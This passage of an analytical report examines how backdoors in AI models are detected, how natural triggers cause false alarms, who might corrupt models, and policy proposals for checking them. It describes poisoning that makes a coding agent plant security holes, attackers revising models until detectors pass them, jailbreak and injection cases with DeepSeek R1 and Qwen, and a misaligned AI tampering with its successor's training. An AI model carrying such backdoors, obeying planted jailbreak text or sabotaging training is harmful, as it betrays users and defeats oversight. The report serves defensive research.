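TrojAI's results belong in the bottom row, because the organisers corrupted about half of the models. This base rate doesn't affect the AUC, but it does affect the probabilities that detectors report. If a detector gives accurate probabilities on TrojAI's models, corrupted models get a score of 0.9 nine times as often as clean ones. Where one model in 1,000 is corrupted, a model with the same score has about a 0.9 per cent chance of being corrupted.

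### What a pass adds

A pass from this detector divides the odds that a model is corrupted by 9.5, whatever the base rate. If half of the models tested are corrupted, almost one in ten of the models that pass is still corrupted, which is far too many for a hospital or an army. If only one in 1,000 is corrupted, a model that passes was very probably clean even before the test.

The factor of 9.5 also assumes that the detector catches 90 per cent of the attacks the buyer faces. An informed attacker who revises a model until it passes will nearly always get it through. Clean models pass about as often, 95 per cent of the time, so a pass gives the buyer no evidence that such an attacker hasn't corrupted the model.

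Nobody knows the base rate, because researchers have no random sample of real models whose status is certain, and incident records may miss backdoors that work as intended. Scanning a large repository wouldn't be enough to determine it. If one model in 1,000 were corrupted, the detector would flag 5.085 per cent of the repository, compared with 5 per cent if every model were clean. To interpret that difference, researchers would need to know the false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but a test with 15 false alarms on 300 clean models would only narrow it to between about 3 and 8 per cent.

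Measuring the false positive rate also requires models known to be clean. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that most detectors need such models to set their thresholds, and that anyone who has a clean model for the same task could use it instead of the suspect one.

### Triggers that nobody planted

In some false alarms, the detector flags a model that has nothing wrong with it. In others, it finds a natural trojan, which is a working trigger that the model learned without an attacker. *TABOR* (2019) reported natural trojans early on, when a search for triggers in road-sign classifiers found working triggers besides the planted one.

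*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an image classifier that can recognise hummingbirds and juncos. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels, showing something like a junco's eye and beak, made it label 78 per cent of hummingbird pictures as juncos. Such triggers are hard to avoid when classes look alike. In one clean TrojAI model, two kinds of sign were both blue octagons and differed only in a small central symbol. The scanner ABS found a patch resembling that symbol and wrongly reported a backdoor.

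Up to 40 per cent of the 552 clean models in that TrojAI round had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The planted patches covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner had to search for patches as large as 3,200 pixels to find them all. When Liu and colleagues set ABS to search for patches up to that size, it wrongly flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models.

Their remedy is a filter that compares two sets of internal features. The first is the smallest set that distinguishes the two classes, meaning that swapping those features between pictures also swaps the labels. The second is the set that the trigger changes. If the two sets largely overlap, as they would for the junco's beak, the filter treats the trigger as natural. This removed 78 to 100 per cent of ABS's false positives, but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30 per cent. Suppose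 such a filter cut the false positive rate in the earlier example from 5 to 1 per cent and the detection rate from 90 to 81 per cent. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the probability that a flagged model is corrupted would rise from 1.8 to 7.5 per cent. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to evade it by building a trigger from the target class's own features.

#### How common they are

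Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that somebody intended it. To find candidates, they used each TrojAI team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of the teams got wrong. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models. Chance could explain some of them. If four detectors each wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean models at random, about 5 per cent of clean models would be flagged by at least two detectors.

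In some rounds, the candidates had received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deceptive inputs. The organisers used this training partly to make clean models easier to tell from corrupted ones. In one round on text classifiers, half of the candidates were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 collections. But many models with the same settings caused no trouble, and the researchers had not yet shown that the candidates contained working triggers.

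Reese and colleagues looked for natural vulnerabilities in TrojAI's road-sign classifiers from September 2022 by computing patches that would make each model misread signs. In corrupted models, the most effective small patches often reproduced the effect of the planted trigger. Excluding those patches, clean and corrupted models were about equally easy to fool. No remaining small patch on a sign worked more than 80 per cent of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not seem to be distorting TrojAI's scores.

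That conclusion is safest for the round they tested, which had the smallest share of candidates of any round, one in 108 clean models. In their report's closing chapter, they write that natural vulnerabilities often led to false positives, which fits the earlier rounds better.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched more widely in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They looked for natural equivalents of 20 published kinds of backdoor attack in 56 ordinary models from the internet, most of them image classifiers. They found 315, with at least one in every model. One patch covered 0.9 per cent of the picture and made a classifier mislabel 94 per cent of 50,000 pictures. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the verdict on 90 per cent of the test reviews. TrojAI's adversarial training may be one reason Reese and colleagues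 found only weaker patches.

Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315. Better trigger reconstruction would presumably find more, which could increase the number of false alarms. A buyer who rejected every model with a working trigger would reject all 56.

There are no comparable figures for large language models. Reese and colleagues describe natural trojans in these models as harmful responses that arise from patterns or biases in ordinary training data. But their experiments on language models tested only how deliberately corrupted models respond to planted triggers, so they don't show how often clean models have natural trojans.

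### Cats in hats

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that training data alone cannot show whether a feature is natural or planted, which suggests that a better filter would not solve the problem. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The altered pictures were plausible, and their unchanged labels were still correct. But a model trained on the altered collection tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when the researchers added a hat.

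An attacker doesn't have to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", because the model already learned that association from its training set. Two data sets could be identical even though an attacker added the photographs of cats in hats to one and cat owners happened to take the ones in the other. A detector that sees only the data must return the same result for both, so it will be wrong about one.

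Every detection method therefore has to assume something about the data or the attack, as Neural Cleanse does about the size of the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues wanted an assumption that an attacker couldn't violate without weakening the attack. They assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data set.

They define strength by how much one more example changes the model. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with feature $\phi$ when $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The strength is

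$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

The model should rarely give the attacker's answer to a triggered input if its training data included none of the poisoned examples, and should usually give it if the data included all of them. The frequency of that answer must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between. The formal assumption is that, at a chosen value of $k$, the trigger is stronger by some margin than any other feature that appears in equally many examples.

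To measure a feature's strength without knowing what the feature was, researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 picture collection and estimated how much each training picture affected the network's answer on every other picture. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly reinforced one another, removed the tenth of the data that appeared most often in those groups, and retrained. Across eight attacks, accuracy on pictures containing the trigger rose from between 11 and 76 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by only about two or three percentage points.

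The assumption failed at first for one attack, which had poisoned 5 per cent of the data. Half of the data set contained so many poisoned pictures that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers solved the problem by training on 30 per cent of the data at a time and removing a fifth of the pictures instead of a tenth. They could see what had gone wrong because they knew which pictures they had poisoned.

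This method cleans data more than it tests for tampering. Every data set has a strongest feature, so the method would remove a tenth of the examples even if nobody had tampered with them. It is also impractical for large language models, because it would require training 100,000 of them. And if a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, the method will probably remove the wrong examples. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this limitation because the natural feature would then be the better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one.

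*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which studied language models with harmless planted triggers, warns that backdoors from pre-training may work through a model's normal mechanisms. Detectors that look for unusual internal activity could then miss these backdoors.

### A flaw or an attack?

Someone who cares only about harm can agree with Khaddaj and colleagues. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that sorts aerial photographs and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An adversary could build a pitch on a military base to make the model mistake the base for a school. The model's owner has the same problem whether an attacker planted that association or the model learned it because its training data had too few bases with pitches.

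Tao and colleagues take this position and compare natural backdoors with software bugs, which engineers fix without first asking whether someone planted them. They want developers to make retraining against such flaws a normal part of building a model. In their tests, retraining removed the vulnerabilities they studied and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Liu and colleagues think it matters whether a flaw is natural or planted. They say a user can keep a model with natural flaws and take precautions, but should not use one that somebody deliberately corrupted. They also found planted backdoors easier to remove than natural ones, because a natural trigger may reflect a real resemblance between two classes. They object to blaming a model's maker for an unavoidable flaw.

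Finding the origin of a weakness matters most when an adversary may still be active. Someone who planted one backdoor may have planted others, in the same model or in the supplier's other products, and may still have access. Fixing only the trigger that an inspector found would leave any other backdoors, and any access, in place. The origin also affects who can exploit the weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone might exploit a natural weakness, whereas their cryptographic backdoors work only for someone with the secret key.

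Evidence about who caused a trigger has to come mainly from the model's history. Tao and colleagues could call the 315 backdoors they found natural only because they assumed the models had been trained honestly. Records might show that an insider added a batch of documents to the training data at night, or that the weights changed after approval.

Inspecting a model can sometimes make an innocent explanation implausible. If an agent responds to a connection error by downloading a program from one particular stranger's website, hardly anyone would believe it learned to do so from ordinary training. But inspecting the weights wouldn't show who was responsible. Similarly, a log may trace suspicious training data to a public website without showing why somebody posted it.

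### Combining inspection with history

Because natural triggers don't make training records inconsistent, and rounding noise in a re-run doesn't create triggers, the two kinds of check tend to raise false alarms for different reasons. If their results are independent, both for corrupted models and for clean ones, an investigator can multiply the evidence. Write $E_1$ for the detector's result, $E_2$ for the result of a check on the training records, and $C$ for "the model is corrupted". Then

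$$\frac{P(C\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\text{not }C\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid C)}{P(E_1\mid \text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid C)}{P(E_2\mid \text{not }C)}$$

The detector's flag multiplies the odds that a model is corrupted by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Suppose the records fail their check for half of corrupted models and 2 per cent of clean ones, so that a failure multiplies the odds by 25. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a model that fails both checks has about a 31 per cent chance of being corrupted, compared with 1.8 per cent for a flag alone. If the detector flags the model but the records pass their check, the chance is about 0.9 per cent, and a natural flaw or a mistake is much more likely.

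Multiplying the miss rates of two checks understates the chance that a corrupted model passes both when one person can influence both results. Suppose each check misses 10 per cent of corrupted models. If the misses are independent, one corrupted model in 100 passes both checks. If all the misses are caused by insiders who can disguise the model and also edit the logs, one in ten passes both. A supplier who provides the model, its training log and the reference model could likewise have falsified all three, so a buyer should treat them as a single source.

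A re-run that matches the log is also no evidence against poison that was in the declared data from the start.

The order of the investigation can also create false agreement. An investigator who searches a large enough set of training data for a trigger they already suspect will usually find something. Film reviews, for instance, are bound to contain the word "tomatoes". The investigator should decide before searching what would count as evidence of poisoning and, for comparison, run the same search for unrelated words that are equally common. A developer can make the two checks more independent by putting people who cannot change the weights in charge of the logs.

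## How likely is deliberate corruption, and who should check for it?

Nobody has measured how many models attackers have corrupted, so people debating how much to check rely on indirect evidence, such as who would want to corrupt a model, what else an attacker could do with the same effort, and the few known incidents.

### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne argue that corrupting a model is becoming more rewarding because so many people use the same few models. They open with a fictional story set in 2028, when AI agents write about 95 per cent of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal engineers' credentials at an AI company, work out how its data filters operate, and flood public code repositories with text that gets past the filters. The resulting coding agent adds subtle security holes only when it recognises American software. The company takes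 nine months to notice, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe. In reality, government use of AI is growing. The potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker and think states are the most likely. States have money, skilled teams and a record of attacking industrial control systems, though they risk retaliation if caught and have a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws to exploit. Insiders are moderately likely, since they already have access but the threat of prosecution deters them. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence any internal review. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that concentrated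 power can go unchecked, though none of these involved corrupted AI models.

Banerjee and Aarne thought terrorist groups were also moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed, because most could manage only crude poisoning of public data. The fourth attacker is an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend, which might tamper with the training of its successor. They thought models probably couldn't do this yet but might soon, and that developers who use AI to automate their research would give it plenty of opportunities.

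They rank financial criminals low because ransomware and data theft pay better for less work. A criminal could buy certain shares, then poison a model that investment firms use so that it recommends those shares. But the criminal couldn't predict how much the model would influence trading, and regulators look for unusual trades. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which compares AI systems to human insiders, does include organised crime among the groups that might subvert AI systems.

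The low ranking is more convincing for frontier models than for small open ones. A Lazarus edit can make an agent run an attacker's program, such as ransomware. A criminal could put the edited model in a public repository without breaking into an AI company.

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers working with Forethought argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be enough to deal with a loyalty that a company states openly, but that a secret loyalty is designed to escape them. The models that Lamerton and Roger built show that the attack is feasible for someone who controls fine-tuning, but they don't show how many people have tried it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a corrupted model could pass its loyalty to later models through the synthetic data it writes for them.

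### The sceptical case

ITPro reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use Lazarus outside the laboratory when it announced the research. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam agreed that the research justified some preparation but thought Microsoft's framing "gets ahead of the evidence." He also considered "sleeper agent" a rather cinematic name for a supply-chain attack.

The lack of known cases is good evidence only if somebody would probably have found them. If there are $N$ corrupted models in use, and each has an independent chance $q$ of public exposure, the probability of seeing no cases is

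$$(1-q)^N$$

With ten corrupted models and a 5 per cent chance of exposing each, the chance of exposing none is about 60 per cent. If the chance of exposing each were 50 per cent, the chance of exposing none would be about one in 1,000. The performance of current detectors suggests that the chance of exposing a carefully planted backdoor is low, though a clumsy one might soon attract attention.

Banerjee writes in his newsletter that he knows of few successful sabotage operations, but that this may be survivorship bias. Victims don't like to publicise attacks, and attackers have no reason to. The lack of known cases therefore doesn't prove safety, but the possibility of unreported attacks isn't evidence that they exist, because the public record would look the same if there were none.

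Sceptics can also point out that attackers have easier options. Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs, quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, said that breaking into the training data of Google or OpenAI would be incredibly difficult. He thought it much easier to poison the outside sources that a model consults, such as web pages it finds by searching. An attacker who hides instructions on such a page doesn't have to get them through a training filter, wait months for the next model or hope they survive post-training. Banerjee and Aarne themselves call poisoning public pre-training data a "spray and pray" operation. They also think states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at present, because AI is not yet central to weapons development.

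These easier options don't suit every attacker. A planted web page is useless against a military system that never reads the web, but a backdoor could already be in the model when the military installs it. A backdoor in a popular model can also reach all of its users at once. The sceptical argument is therefore more persuasive about criminals who attack ordinary businesses than about states that attack isolated systems.

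### DeepSeek's R1

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on AI integrity are already happening. Their example is DeepSeek's R1, which they say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored by placing malicious text in public code repositories. The original account doesn't establish this.

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes a prompt that asked DeepSeek's R1 to research what Pliny had written about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. Pliny had a public repository of prompts for getting past the safety rules of more than 25 models. The prompt worked even though R1 had no live internet connection, so they concluded that DeepSeek had trained the model on the repository.

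They observed that the prompt worked, but only inferred how R1 had learned to respond to it. They don't report examining DeepSeek's training data, comparing R1 with a model trained without the repository, or getting confirmation from DeepSeek. R1 might have learned about Pliny from other web pages, or its safety training might have been too weak to make it refuse a direct request. A simple control would have been to repeat the prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If R1 had still dropped its restrictions, the repository would probably not have been the cause.

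A similar trick on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max seems to have worked differently. Pliny claimed to have got past the model's restrictions with text "seeded into the internet months ago", which the model found with its search tool. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at Cato Networks, told The Stack that he would call this indirect prompt injection, meaning the model followed instructions in material it had looked up. It would count as data poisoning only if the model had learned from the repository during training. The R1 case may well be data poisoning, but it is weak evidence that anyone has backdoored a major developer's model.

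Other reported cases involve cruder forms of poisoning. Stuart Millar of the security company Rapid7 mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that users taught to produce racist abuse. The effect was obvious, so this was not a hidden backdoor. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says there is evidence that Russian-operated websites publish propaganda to influence AI training data. That would show that a state is trying to bias models, but not that a model had acquired a backdoor.

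### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

In July 2025, several users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of the company's owner, Elon Musk, before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and it searched for Musk's posts and replied "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports similar searches for questions about abortion and the First Amendment, but not for a question about the best type of mango.

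*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* appears to refer to this case when it mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views. The case shows that a company can release a model that defers to its owner without announcing this behaviour, but not that anyone planted the behaviour, which a secret loyalty requires.

Grok showed the searches in its reasoning, where any user could read them. It also readily repeated its system prompt, xAI's standing instructions, which didn't mention Musk and called for sources representing all sides. The behaviour depended on the wording of the question. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison. In another user's test, it looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

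Willison's best guess was that Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for Musk's view when asked for its own. He thought there was a good chance that this was unintended. xAI later gave much the same explanation and added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI has an interest in this explanation, and the lack of a system prompt instruction to consult Musk doesn't rule out training that encouraged the behaviour. Outsiders would need the training records to determine whether it was deliberate, but the evidence they have seen is at least as consistent with an accident.

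### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government argued in court that a supplier's power to alter its model was itself a security risk. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that the models posed a supply-chain risk, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

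Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* reports that the Pentagon argued Anthropic might disable its technology or change the model's behaviour before or during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could neither see nor switch off its models once deployed, and that the Pentagon could test them beforehand, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

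Technical checks could settle only part of this argument. If the Pentagon could read the weights on its own servers, it could compare their hashes with those of the approved version and detect any later change. Testing before deployment would be less reliable, since tests could miss a behaviour with a narrow trigger. The Pentagon would also have to examine each new version from the start. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust, and Anthropic's lawyer answered that a customer who didn't trust the model could stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

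Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal court in California set aside one designation of Anthropic because the law behind it covered sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company openly enforcing its contract terms. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

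On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" the product under the second law, even without a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" further manipulation. The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor honestly and openly enforcing its restrictions.

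The dispute provides little evidence of how often suppliers corrupt models, because Anthropic had disclosed its restrictions and the majority relied on what the company might do later. But it shows that a government may want assurance against domestic suppliers as well as foreign attackers.

### When a check is worth its cost

A buyer can decide whether to check a model without knowing the exact base rate $\pi$, by working out how high it would have to be to justify the cost. As before, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. Let $L$ be the loss the buyer avoids by catching a corrupted model, $c$ the cost of running the detector and $A$ the cost of investigating a false alarm. The check is worthwhile when

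$$d\pi L > c + f(1-\pi)A$$

The earlier detector has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Running it costs $10,000, and each false alarm costs $100,000. For a buyer who could lose $100 million, the check pays for itself if more than about one model in 6,000 is corrupted. The threshold is about one in 60 for a company that could lose $1 million.

If 1,000 such companies use the same model and corruption would harm them all, a single shared check is worth its cost at a base rate of about one in 60,000. The developer or a public body therefore has good reason to do the expensive checks once. Each company would still need to hash its own copy in case someone had swapped the file, but that costs almost nothing. If an informed attacker has built the model to evade the detector, $d$ is close to zero and running the detector isn't worthwhile at any base rate. The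 money would be better spent on training records or on limiting what the model can do.

Developers can do the most thorough checks because they hold the data, logs and checkpoints, but they are poorly placed to investigate their own executives. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore recommends that developers trust nobody automatically, including executives, when controlling access to training. It also recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from someone other than the model's supplier. But government checkers may have their own interests. Banerjee and Aarne want independent oversight to guard against domestic political capture as well as foreign influence, and they warn that official judgements about a model's political bias could easily become politicised.

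### Programmes after TrojAI

The government red-team exercises and the AI Security Office, both proposed as work beyond TrojAI, would give outside teams access to developers' training systems. TrojAI's detectors did not have this access. The table compares these two proposals with four others.

| Proposal | Who would take part | Access they would need | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government red-team exercises | Intelligence agencies and private security companies | Developers' networks, and copies of their training systems | Recommendation |
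| NIST security levels | Developers, following voluntary standards | Developers' own systems | Recommendation; related work on protecting weights has begun |
| Information-sharing centre | Developers, data-centre operators and security agencies | Incident reports and intelligence, not weights | Recommendation; a White House plan calls for a narrower version |
| AI Security Office | Red and blue teams under a new government office | Data selection and post-training at leading developers | Proposal for a $250 million pilot |
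| AI Forge | University researchers | Frontier models and large-scale computing | Workshop held; research challenges published |
| Buying from several vendors | Any buyer | Only the models' outputs | Buyers can do this now |

Banerjee and Aarne would divide the red-team exercises in two, because few teams are expert in both network intrusion and machine learning. Intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems. Private companies would try to corrupt models on isolated copies of the training system, since an attack on a real run could waste millions of dollars. The companies would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then get less of both in later rounds to show how much an attacker needs. One or two developers would volunteer at first, and participation could become compulsory for large federal contractors by the third year. Banerjee and Aarne don't know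 how to run such an exercise for pre-training, because later training might remove the corruption.

Their proposed NIST standards would have three levels. The first would defend against groups of about ten experienced people with up to $1 million, and the third against state operations with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. Buyers could ask for protection suited to a particular threat, but a developer's compliance wouldn't show that its model was clean. The information-sharing centre would warn developers about attacks seen elsewhere. Companies already share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Banerjee and Aarne say companies need protection from competition law to share details of poisoning attacks.

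IFP thinks TrojAI addressed the right problem, but on too small a scale and without working closely enough with frontier developers, so it proposes a larger effort. The proposed AI Security Office would report to the Commerce and Defense departments, keep its staff below 200 and spend about 80 per cent of its money on outside work. A successful pilot could grow into a programme costing billions. Comparing a model with its original can expose a weight edit, and some probes work well on test models, but neither method works against every attack. IFP overstates this gap when it justifies its proposal partly by saying that there are no known strategies for detecting, preventing or mitigating sleeper agents.

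AI Forge is further along. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs it with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* sets research challenges that grew partly out of a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. One challenge is to limit how much suspect data can influence a model, on the premise that nobody can guarantee the integrity of internet-scale data. Another is to create a verifiable record of an AI system from training to deployment, including parts that other AI systems wrote. DARPA invites universities to propose projects, but the programme guide gives no budget and names no winners. These projects would develop methods, but somebody else would still have to check the models people use.

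Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that governments buy from several developers and have the models check one another's work. If each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted, the chance that both are is one in 10,000. But if half of that risk comes from poisoned web pages that both developers would collect, the chance that both are corrupted is about one in 200. Using several vendors therefore protects better against an insider at one company than against poisoned public data. Cross-checking helps only if the second model is given the same task and the buyer can tell which model is wrong when they disagree.

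### Findings that would change the estimate

A confirmed attack on a widely used model would raise the estimate most. To confirm one, investigators would need to find the suspect text in the developer's training data, show that the behaviour disappears in a model trained without that text, and find evidence that somebody put it there deliberately. DeepSeek could check the first of these by searching R1's training data for Pliny's repository.

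Red-team results would help distinguish the risk posed by outsiders from the risk posed by insiders. If skilled teams repeatedly failed to get a backdoor through a modern developer's filters and post-training using only public data, outsiders would look much less dangerous. If a team with one employee's normal access succeeded quickly, developers would have reason to tighten internal controls even without a known incident. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls for such feasibility tests, including attacks that poison several stages of training or the reasoning text a model learns from.

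Repositories could also compare large random samples of uploaded models with the originals that uploaders say they modified. If this comparison reliably caught concentrated weight edits and found no malicious ones in 3,000 models, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 models in that repository had such an edit. The comparison would not reveal poisoned training data or corruption already present in the originals.
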